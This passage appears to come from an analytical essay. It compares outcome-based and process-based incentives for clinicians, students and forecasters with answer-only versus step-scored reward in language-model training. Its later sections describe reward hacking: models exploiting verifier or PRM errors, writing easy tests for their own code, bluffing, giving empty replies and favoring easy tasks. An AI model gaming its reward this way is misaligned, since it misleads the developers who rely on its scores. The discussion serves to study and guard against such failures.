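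Highly trained providers on outcome contracts were also 36 percentage points more likely than similar providers without incentive pay to say they had tried new strategies. This fits the idea that paying for results encourages people to use their own knowledge, though the evidence is self-reported. The effect of outcome pay may also depend on personality. J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, reports in its summary *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India* that outcome pay reduced bleeding by about 13 points among less conscientious providers and had no effect among more conscientious ones.

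One apparent side effect of outcome pay was that mothers in that group received less advice on caring for their newborns. The researchers had included newborn deaths in the contract to stop providers from neglecting babies, but providers thought these deaths depended mostly on what families did at home. When asked which of the four problems was most important to reduce, 75% of providers chose bleeding and 9% chose newborn deaths. Providers on the outcome contract would earn nothing from advice they expected to make no difference. Those on the guideline contract earned money for giving the advice whether or not it worked, and they didn't give less of it.

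### Why the funder reported a different result

The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped to fund the trial, published a brief about it in October 2017, *Improving maternal and child health in India*. According to the brief, providers paid for following guidelines had fewer cases of severe bleeding than those paid for reducing such bleeding. A reader would conclude that only paying providers to follow guidelines worked.

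The brief draws on the 2016 report, which found that guideline pay reduced severe bleeding by 9.9 percentage points, or 28%, and that outcome pay had no effect. The 2019 paper reanalyzed the same trial and found that both worked. The simplest versions of the two analyses are easy to compare because each uses 2,890 mothers. These versions leave out the characteristics of mothers and providers.

| Analysis | Guideline pay | Outcome pay | Variation in bleeding explained |
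|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | −11.9 points | −2.3 points | 10.5% |
| 2019 | −8.4 points | −6.2 points | 26.6% |

The main difference is probably that the 2019 analysis adjusted for who had interviewed each mother. If an interviewer whose questions led more mothers to report bleeding happened to visit more of the outcome-pay group, outcome pay would look less effective than it was. Comparing mothers who had the same interviewer removes this problem. The adjustment evidently mattered, because the share of variation the analysis could explain more than doubled.

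The researchers had planned this adjustment before they surveyed any mothers, so they probably didn't choose it to get a better result. The 2016 report also describes it in the methods section, but the notes to its results list only an adjustment for district. The rate of severe bleeding in the unpaid group was 34.8% in the 2016 table and 36.5% in the 2019 one, so the researchers may also have revised how they classified mothers' answers.

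The later analysis is the better guide, but the evidence is stronger for guideline pay than for outcome pay. Guideline pay reduced bleeding in both analyses, while the benefit of outcome pay depends on how the researchers handled differences between interviewers.

### Avoiding risky patients

A provider can also improve results by treating healthier people. Suppose a heart surgeon operates on 100 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and on 10 very sick patients, of whom 15% die. The surgeon's death rate is 3.5 out of 110, or 3.2%. If the surgeon turns away the very sick patients, the rate falls to 2%. But if 30% of those patients die without surgery, the expected number of deaths among all 110 people rises from 3.5 to 5.

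New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery around 1990, and Pennsylvania soon followed. Both states adjusted the figures for how sick the patients were. The adjustment gives surgeons less reason to avoid sick patients, but a surgeon may notice risks that the formula leaves out.

In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues compared older heart patients in these two states with similar patients elsewhere, before and after publication began. They found that surgery shifted towards healthier patients. One benefit was that sick patients became more likely to go to hospitals suited to difficult cases, but overall, spending rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. They concluded that publishing the figures had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

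Other researchers had judged New York's program a success. Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that the state's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery had fallen by 41% in about three years. In 1998, Peterson and colleagues found that deaths among older bypass patients had fallen faster in New York than in the country as a whole. They also looked for signs that surgeons were turning patients away, but found that older New Yorkers had not become more likely to leave the state for surgery and that those who had heart attacks were increasingly likely to get a bypass.

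These findings conflict less than they seem to. A study of surgical patients can't detect harm to people whom surgeons turned away, so Dranove and colleagues included heart attack patients whether or not they had an operation. A weakness of their method is that it assumes care in New York and Pennsylvania would otherwise have changed as it did in other states. A rise in total operations also doesn't show that the sickest patients got their share. In a survey that Schneider and Epstein published in 1996, 59% of Pennsylvania cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons willing to operate on severely ill patients. Cardiologists who disliked the reports had a reason to give that answer, but the survey is hard to dismiss entirely.

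The providers in Karnataka showed no sign of avoiding risky patients. Their contracts became void if they sent such patients elsewhere, and the researchers checked by interviewing women in the surrounding communities. Mothers treated by the two paid groups of providers had a higher predicted risk of complications than those treated by the unpaid group, perhaps because better care attracted them. Rewarding results may therefore do less harm when someone also monitors which patients providers accept, which is easier in a trial with 135 small clinics than across a whole state.

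### When better compliance doesn't improve health

Checking steps avoids some of these problems, but it helps patients only if following the steps improves their health. The BetterBirth trial tested this in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. Coaches encouraged birth attendants to use the World Health Organization's Safe Childbirth Checklist, which covers basic practices such as washing hands and taking the mother's blood pressure. The trial compared 60 health facilities that received coaching with 60 that didn't, and followed more than 150,000 births. It didn't include payment for performance.

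In *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (2017), Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues reported that after two months of coaching, attendants carried out 73% of the recommended practices, compared with 42% in facilities without coaching. But the share of births that ended in a death or a serious complication for the mother was nearly the same, at 15.1% in the coached facilities and 15.3% in the others. Mohanan and colleagues summarize this as care improving somewhat without an improvement in health.

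The checklist may still have done some good. The uncertainty range ran from a reduction in harm of about a sixth to a similar increase. Compliance was also incomplete, and had fallen to 62% by 12 months, after the coaching had ended. Some deaths may depend on things a checklist can't supply, such as emergency surgery or an attendant skilled enough to act on a dangerous blood pressure reading. An attendant completes the checklist step by taking the reading, even if no one responds to it.

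A target for a step can also make care worse. In the early 2000s, US authorities began to measure how often hospitals gave pneumonia patients their first antibiotic within four hours of arrival. Studies of hospital records gave the target some support, since they had found slightly lower death rates among older patients who got antibiotics early. But pneumonia can be hard to diagnose in four hours, and waiting for a clearer diagnosis could mean missing the target. The measure covered only patients whose final diagnosis was pneumonia, so giving antibiotics to people who turned out to have something else did not lower a hospital's score.

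In *Misdiagnosis of Community-Acquired Pneumonia and Inappropriate Utilization of Antibiotics* (2007), Kanwar, Brar and colleagues examined the records of 518 patients admitted to one hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia. Between 2003 and 2005, as the hospital adopted the four-hour target, the share who got antibiotics in time rose from 54% to 66%, while the share still diagnosed with pneumonia at discharge fell from 76% to 59%. A comparison of two years at one hospital can't prove that the target caused the extra misdiagnoses, but they are what we would expect from the incentive. The authorities later relaxed the limit to six hours and eventually dropped the measure.

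The antibiotic target and the childbirth checklist failed in different ways. In the BetterBirth trial, attendants followed more of the checklist, and most of what they did was probably worth doing, but it wasn't enough. The antibiotic target rewarded giving the drug quickly but not judging who needed it, which is what makes speed useful.

### What reviews of payment schemes find

Reviews of payment for performance generally find that it changes what clinicians do more reliably than it improves patients' health. In a 2017 review of 69 studies, Mendelson, Kondo and colleagues found weak evidence that it improves care outside hospitals, and no consistent effect on health. Diaconu, Falconer and colleagues reviewed 59 studies from low- and middle-income countries in 2021 for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. They found mixed effects, and much of the evidence was of low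 quality.

Parkinson, Meacock and colleagues (2019), in *Designing and using incentives to support recruitment and retention in clinical trials*, used research on payment for performance to advise people who run medical trials. They concluded that incentives for processes generally work better than incentives for outcomes, but they didn't assess the quality of the studies they drew on. Many studies also judge a scheme by how much it improves whatever it pays for. A clinic has more control over whether it measures patients' blood pressure than over how many of them have strokes, so payment for a process can look more effective even if it does no more for patients.

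Rewards for results have sometimes improved health. Mohanan and colleagues cite a trial in China that paid primary school principals for reducing anemia among their pupils. Anemia fell by about a quarter within a school year. Iron levels are easy to measure, and a principal can raise them by changing school meals or handing out supplements. A maternity provider has much less control over whether a newborn survives.

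Parkinson and colleagues advise paying for a process only when there is strong evidence that it causes the desired result. Giving drugs to reduce bleeding after birth meets that condition. The four-hour target relied on a link between early antibiotics and survival in people with pneumonia, but a hospital could meet it more often by treating people without pneumonia.

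## Do the lessons from students and clinicians apply to models?

Economists have a general theory of when to pay workers for following a procedure (their inputs) and when to pay them for results (their output). It gives a common way to compare clinicians, students and models, although parts of it depend on traits that models lack, such as a dislike of effort and risk.

### Paying for inputs and paying for outputs

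Output pay lets workers use their own knowledge, but it makes their earnings depend partly on luck. Input pay removes the luck and protects workers who are wrong about what works, but it holds skilled workers to rules that may not suit their situation.

Mohanan and colleagues express this in a simple model. The health of a provider's patients is

y = h(θ₁e₁, θ₂e₂, ε)

where e₁ and e₂ are the amounts of two kinds of care, θ₁ and θ₂ are how well each kind works at this clinic, and ε is luck. The health authority knows how θ₁ and θ₂ vary across clinics, but can't write a separate contract for each clinic's values. Skilled providers know their own clinic's values, while unskilled ones have them wrong.

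Under input pay w(e₁, e₂), a provider chooses the care that maximizes

U(w(e₁, e₂)) − v₁(e₁) − v₂(e₂)

where U is the value of the money to the provider, and v₁ and v₂ are the costs of the effort. Neither θ nor ε appears, so the provider bears no risk, and skilled and unskilled providers choose the same care. (This assumes that providers don't give extra care out of concern for their patients.) Under output pay, the payment depends on y, so a provider's choice depends on what that provider believes about θ₁ and θ₂.

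For example, suppose a provider divides ten hours between two kinds of care, and each kind improves health by its θ times the square root of the hours spent on it. At this clinic θ₁ is 2 and θ₂ is 1, but the guidelines are designed for an average clinic and recommend five hours of each. The skilled provider knows these values, and the unskilled one has them reversed. The table shows the resulting health.

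| Provider | Input pay | Output pay |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 6.7 (5 and 5 hours) | 7.1 (8 and 2 hours) |
| Unskilled | 6.7 (5 and 5 hours) | 5.7 (2 and 8 hours) |

The Karnataka trial gave weak evidence of this gap between skilled and unskilled providers under output pay.

Paying a worker for output costs more when output depends partly on luck. If a worker values money by its square root, an even chance of 200 or nothing pays 100 on average but is worth only as much to the worker as a certain 50. An employer who offers the gamble therefore has to pay more on average than one who offers an equally attractive fixed wage.

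### When part of a job goes unmeasured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One example is the debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the narrow skills on the test.

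Let B₁ and B₂ be the value of a little more effort on tested and untested skills. Let C₂₂ be how quickly effort on untested skills gets harder as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ how much harder it gets when the teacher puts more effort into tested skills. If the test is perfectly accurate and the teacher does some of both, the best rate of pay for test results is

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the two kinds of teaching don't affect each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the best pay rate is the full value, 1. If they compete for the teacher's time and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.6, the best rate falls to 0.4. If teaching one makes the other easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative, and a C₁₂/C₂₂ of −0.5 raises the best rate to 1.5.

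Sometimes it is best to offer no incentive pay. Suppose a homeowner hires a builder for a job that is worthless without attention to detail, which the homeowner can't measure. If the homeowner offers a bonus for finishing on time, the builder will put all their effort into speed and none into detail. With a fixed wage, a builder who enjoys working up to a point will do that much work and divide it however the homeowner asks. This argument doesn't depend on luck, so it holds even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

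The probabilities of a model's possible completions add up to 1, so training that makes one method more common must make others less common, much as spending more of a working day on one task leaves less time for others. Rewarding right answers therefore discourages sound working whenever a trick such as crossing out digits succeeds more often than the model's attempts at division.

Some training failures look like the neglect that multitask theory predicts. When Fan and colleagues first scored a shopping agent's actions, purchases scored below average, so the agent browsed more and bought less. Palandye and colleagues rewarded a model only for steps that matched a reference solution, and it wrote fewer valid solutions overall than their other models.

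The advice to pay a fixed wage doesn't apply to models. A builder on a fixed wage still works, but a model that gets the same reward for every completion learns nothing from that reward. The nearest equivalent is a weak incentive. A developer can stop training early, or penalize the model for drifting from its starting point, to keep sound habits it learned from human solutions. This makes sense only if the model already has such habits.

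Another recommendation does apply to models. When an employer can't measure an important task, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest restricting the activities that compete with it. A developer can likewise prevent a coding agent from editing the tests that determine its reward. This works whether or not the agent resembles a human worker, because it removes the option.

### Answering for a process or a result

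Psychologists have run experiments that resemble these contracts, comparing people who expect to justify how they reached a decision (process accountability) with people who expect to be judged only on the result (outcome accountability). Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review is a standard source for the view that process accountability encourages more careful and self-critical thinking, but Lerner and Tetlock also found cases where accountability made no difference or did harm.

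In a well-known 1992 study, Simonson and Staw tested whether accountability affects people's tendency to put more money into a failing project. People who had to justify how they made their decisions did this less, while people who answered for results tended to do it more. Simonson and Staw suggested that the first group thought more carefully, but Moser, Wolff and Soucek point out in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique* that they didn't measure this. Other researchers later repeated the study closely and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They also found none in a second attempt with stronger instructions and more participants. The original result is therefore a poor basis for predictions about models.

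Process accountability may also help only with certain tasks. De Langhe's *Contingencies* (2011) describes an experiment in which 131 students learned to predict how popular phones would be with elderly customers. The phones differed in color, shape and number of buttons. Each student made 120 predictions and saw the true score after each one. Some students expected an interview about how they made their predictions, and the others expected to be judged on accuracy alone. Everyone got the same feedback, so the experiment isolated the effect of what students expected to be judged on.

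For about half the students, a phone's popularity was

1 + 3C₁ + 2C₂ + C₃

plus a small random amount, where each C is 1 if the phone had a certain feature and 0 if not. For the rest, the features interacted, so a feature that helped one phone could hurt another. A phone with all three features then scored 1, the same as a phone with none.

Students who expected to explain their process made more accurate predictions when the features added up, but not when they interacted. De Langhe attributes this to people looking for a rule about each feature when they have to justify a judgment, whereas the interacting features were easier to learn by remembering whole phones. A second experiment with 87 students had a similar result, but only those with lower scores on a reasoning test benefited. In the model of maternity pay, a focus on the process can also help the less able, but the model predicts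 harm to the more able, which this experiment didn't find.

These experiments compared the two kinds of accountability only with each other, so they can't show whether answering for the process helped or answering for results did harm. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) included people who didn't have to justify anything. In the first experiment, 144 people estimated how poisonous imaginary bugs were from four features that interacted. Over 250 attempts, one group had to justify 20 randomly chosen estimates clearly enough for someone else to reproduce them. This didn't change their accuracy or their strategy, and the data favored "no effect" by about five to one. A second experiment, with features whose effects added up, found no benefit either. So judging De Langhe's students on results may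 have made them worse, though the studies also differed in how people had to justify themselves.

### A year of forecasting

A much larger and longer study found an advantage for outcome accountability. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) had 1,850 people spend ten months forecasting political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All the forecasters received the same training and learned how the events turned out. The researchers judged some on accuracy, some on their process and some on both.

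Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from how other forecasters rated each person's written explanations. In the table, an error of 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question gives 0.5.

| What the researchers judged | Error of the group's average forecast | How often an explanation led a reader to change a forecast |
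|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The gap between the accuracy and process groups grew over the ten months, though it was smaller for individual forecasters than for the group averages. About 20% of the process group dropped out, compared with 15% of the accuracy group, so the groups may not have stayed fully comparable. Chang and colleagues also tested only one version of each system, and better guidelines might have produced better forecasts.

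Forecasters who said they used the recommended methods were more accurate in every group. But the group with the strongest incentive to use them made the least accurate forecasts. A measure that identifies good forecasters can therefore make a poor incentive. Developers have likewise found that some process reward models (PRMs) are good at choosing among finished solutions but fail when used as the reward in training.

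The process group's explanations were the most persuasive. Readers who changed a forecast because of one improved about as much as readers persuaded by the other groups' explanations, so the extra persuasiveness wasn't misleading. However, the process group's own forecasts were no better than the other groups'.

People can also tailor their reasoning to whoever will judge it. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Those who had to answer to others sometimes emphasized information that these people would find acceptable over the most accurate information. A model that learns the style a PRM scores highly produces similarly tailored reasoning, though it need not have an internal representation of what the PRM rewards.

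### How a reward changes a person and a model

The providers in Karnataka received their performance pay only once, at the end of the trial. The payments themselves can't have taught them anything before then, so any effect during the trial came from knowing the contract and expecting the money. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the software changes a model's weights after each batch of attempts, whether or not the model has any information about the reward.

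A student who hears that a teacher never marks explanations can stop writing them that day. Training can make a model's short explanations more common only after the model writes one by chance and earns at least as good a reward for it. The model is therefore slower than the student to respond to a new rule, but it can also learn a habit that nobody would have thought of, as long as it happens to try it and earns a high reward.

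People also dislike effort, so students skip written steps that earn no marks. Nothing comparable stops a model from writing 23,000 tokens about one problem, unless the developer limits or penalizes length. When only the answer is rewarded, adding a length penalty should remove checks and explanations that rarely change the answer, much like those a busy student leaves out. Researchers could test this by comparing how many such steps remain with and without the penalty.

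Students and models also get different feedback. A tutor can tell a student why a step is wrong, which may help the student avoid the mistake in problems that look quite different. A step score of 0 makes the step less likely but doesn't explain what was wrong with it. A developer could give a model written comments, but that would be a different kind of training from either of the rewards compared here. The large benefits of step-by-step tutoring are therefore only an analogy for step-level supervision. The physics students who kept retrying their homework without improving are also only an analogy, since boredom and deadlines probably explain much of their behavior.

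People can return to old habits when an incentive ends. Indian birth attendants, for example, followed less of the childbirth checklist after their coaching stopped. A model, however, keeps a habit until further training changes it.

### Does skill matter for models?

The input and output model suggests that step scores should help weak models more than strong ones. How well answer-only reward works does depend on a model's starting ability. If a model never solves a problem, there is nothing for the reward to reinforce, and Bottman and Oblomkov's models drifted towards bluffing when they started out too bad at giving honest answers. In two of the comparisons on training with steps, the larger model also gained less than the smaller one.

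Unskilled providers and weak models are at a disadvantage for different reasons, however. An unskilled provider makes bad choices because of false beliefs, which a single payment at the end doesn't correct. A weak model has too few successes to learn from. If it sometimes succeeds by a sound method, and that method works better than its alternatives, answer-only training can correct its bad habits over many attempts. A weak model's disadvantage may therefore be temporary, while an unskilled provider's could last for the whole contract.

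A good test would train several sizes of the same model on the same problems, once with answer-only reward and once with step scores. The gap between the two should shrink as the model's success rate before training rises. The test could also check whether step scores eventually limit a strong model, as guidelines can limit a skilled clinician. The comparisons from 2026 used models too small to settle this.

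The forecasting study suggests a second prediction, that any advantage of step scores should shrink over a long training run. This fits Cheng and colleagues' results, in which training with the weakest-step reward improved the model faster than answer-only reward but finished barely ahead, and longer training against the PRM collapsed. The causes may differ, since the forecasters' process scores may have led them to focus on the wrong things, whereas the model learned to exploit errors in its PRM.

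### Luck and the people who judge it

A completion that reaches the right answer by luck resembles a patient who recovers despite poor care, but luck is a smaller problem for a model than for a clinic. With 21 mothers and a true bleeding rate of 35%, a provider's measured rate is typically off by about 10 percentage points. With 5,000 attempts, the error would be about 0.7 points. The developer also doesn't have to pay a model extra for bearing risk. Luck does make training noisier, but the developer can reduce that noise with more attempts.

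Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the right answer every time, so more attempts don't remove a trick like this. In this respect, the trick is more like a flaw in the exam than a lucky recovery.

Outcome bias, by contrast, suggests that models that judge steps may score the same steps differently depending on the final answer. Van Sassen and colleagues showed supervisors the same reasoning with a good or a bad ending. Researchers could test a judge model in the same way, by showing it the same steps followed by a right or a wrong final answer. The ending might affect the scores of a judge that reads the whole solution or sees the answer key, but it couldn't affect those of a PRM that scores each step using only the text so far.

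Telling the judge to focus on the reasoning may not be enough. In an experiment by Tetlock and a colleague, people held accountable for their decision process reacted more strongly to near misses than people held accountable only for results. They were less satisfied with the quality of their decisions when they had nearly lost, and more satisfied when they had nearly won. A test of judge models could therefore also vary how close the wrong answer is to the right one.

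### Choosing easy cases

Heart surgeons can lower their patients' death rates by turning away very sick people. A model in ordinary training can't avoid hard problems in the same way, because the developer chooses the problems. Exploiting a weak verifier is more like falsifying a patient's record, since it raises the score on a case the model already has.

The parallel is much closer when a model has some control over its task. In the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model wrote the tests that its own program had to pass, and ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write easy ones. Agents that choose which tasks to attempt, or that can decline a question without penalty, should also tend to favor easy ones under answer-only reward. Developers can check for this by scoring the agent on a fixed set of tasks that includes the ones it would have avoided.

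The researchers in Karnataka took similar precautions. They surveyed about 75 households around each clinic to look for bad results that providers had left off their patient lists and risky patients they had sent elsewhere. They also kept the survey questions that determined the payments secret, even from the interviewers who first explained the contracts.

Secrecy protects a verifier less than it protects a payment formula. A provider who gets one payment at the end can learn little about how the researchers calculated it. A model in training gets a reward after every attempt, and Pu and colleagues' run included about 259,000 attempts. Each reward reveals a little about what the verifier accepts, so the model can learn to exploit a gap in hidden tests if it happens to hit that gap often enough.

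### Visible and hidden mistakes

Many of the physics teachers Henderson and colleagues studied took off points for visible mistakes but not for missing explanations. Students might notice this by comparing marks. GRPO explicitly compares the scores of a model's answers to the same question, so a judge that penalizes only visible errors should teach the model to write less.

Some models have already shown an extreme form of this problem. When their reward depended only on their lowest-scoring step, they learned to reply with "Thank you" or a single safe sentence. Adding a reward for the right answer rules out such empty replies, but a model can still do what the students did and give a correct answer with most of the reasoning missing.

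Researchers could test this by training one model with a judge that penalizes only visible errors, and another with a judge that also penalizes unjustified jumps. Both models would get the same reward for the final answer. If the prediction is right, the first model will leave out more of its reasoning, and people who fill in the missing steps will find mistakes in them.
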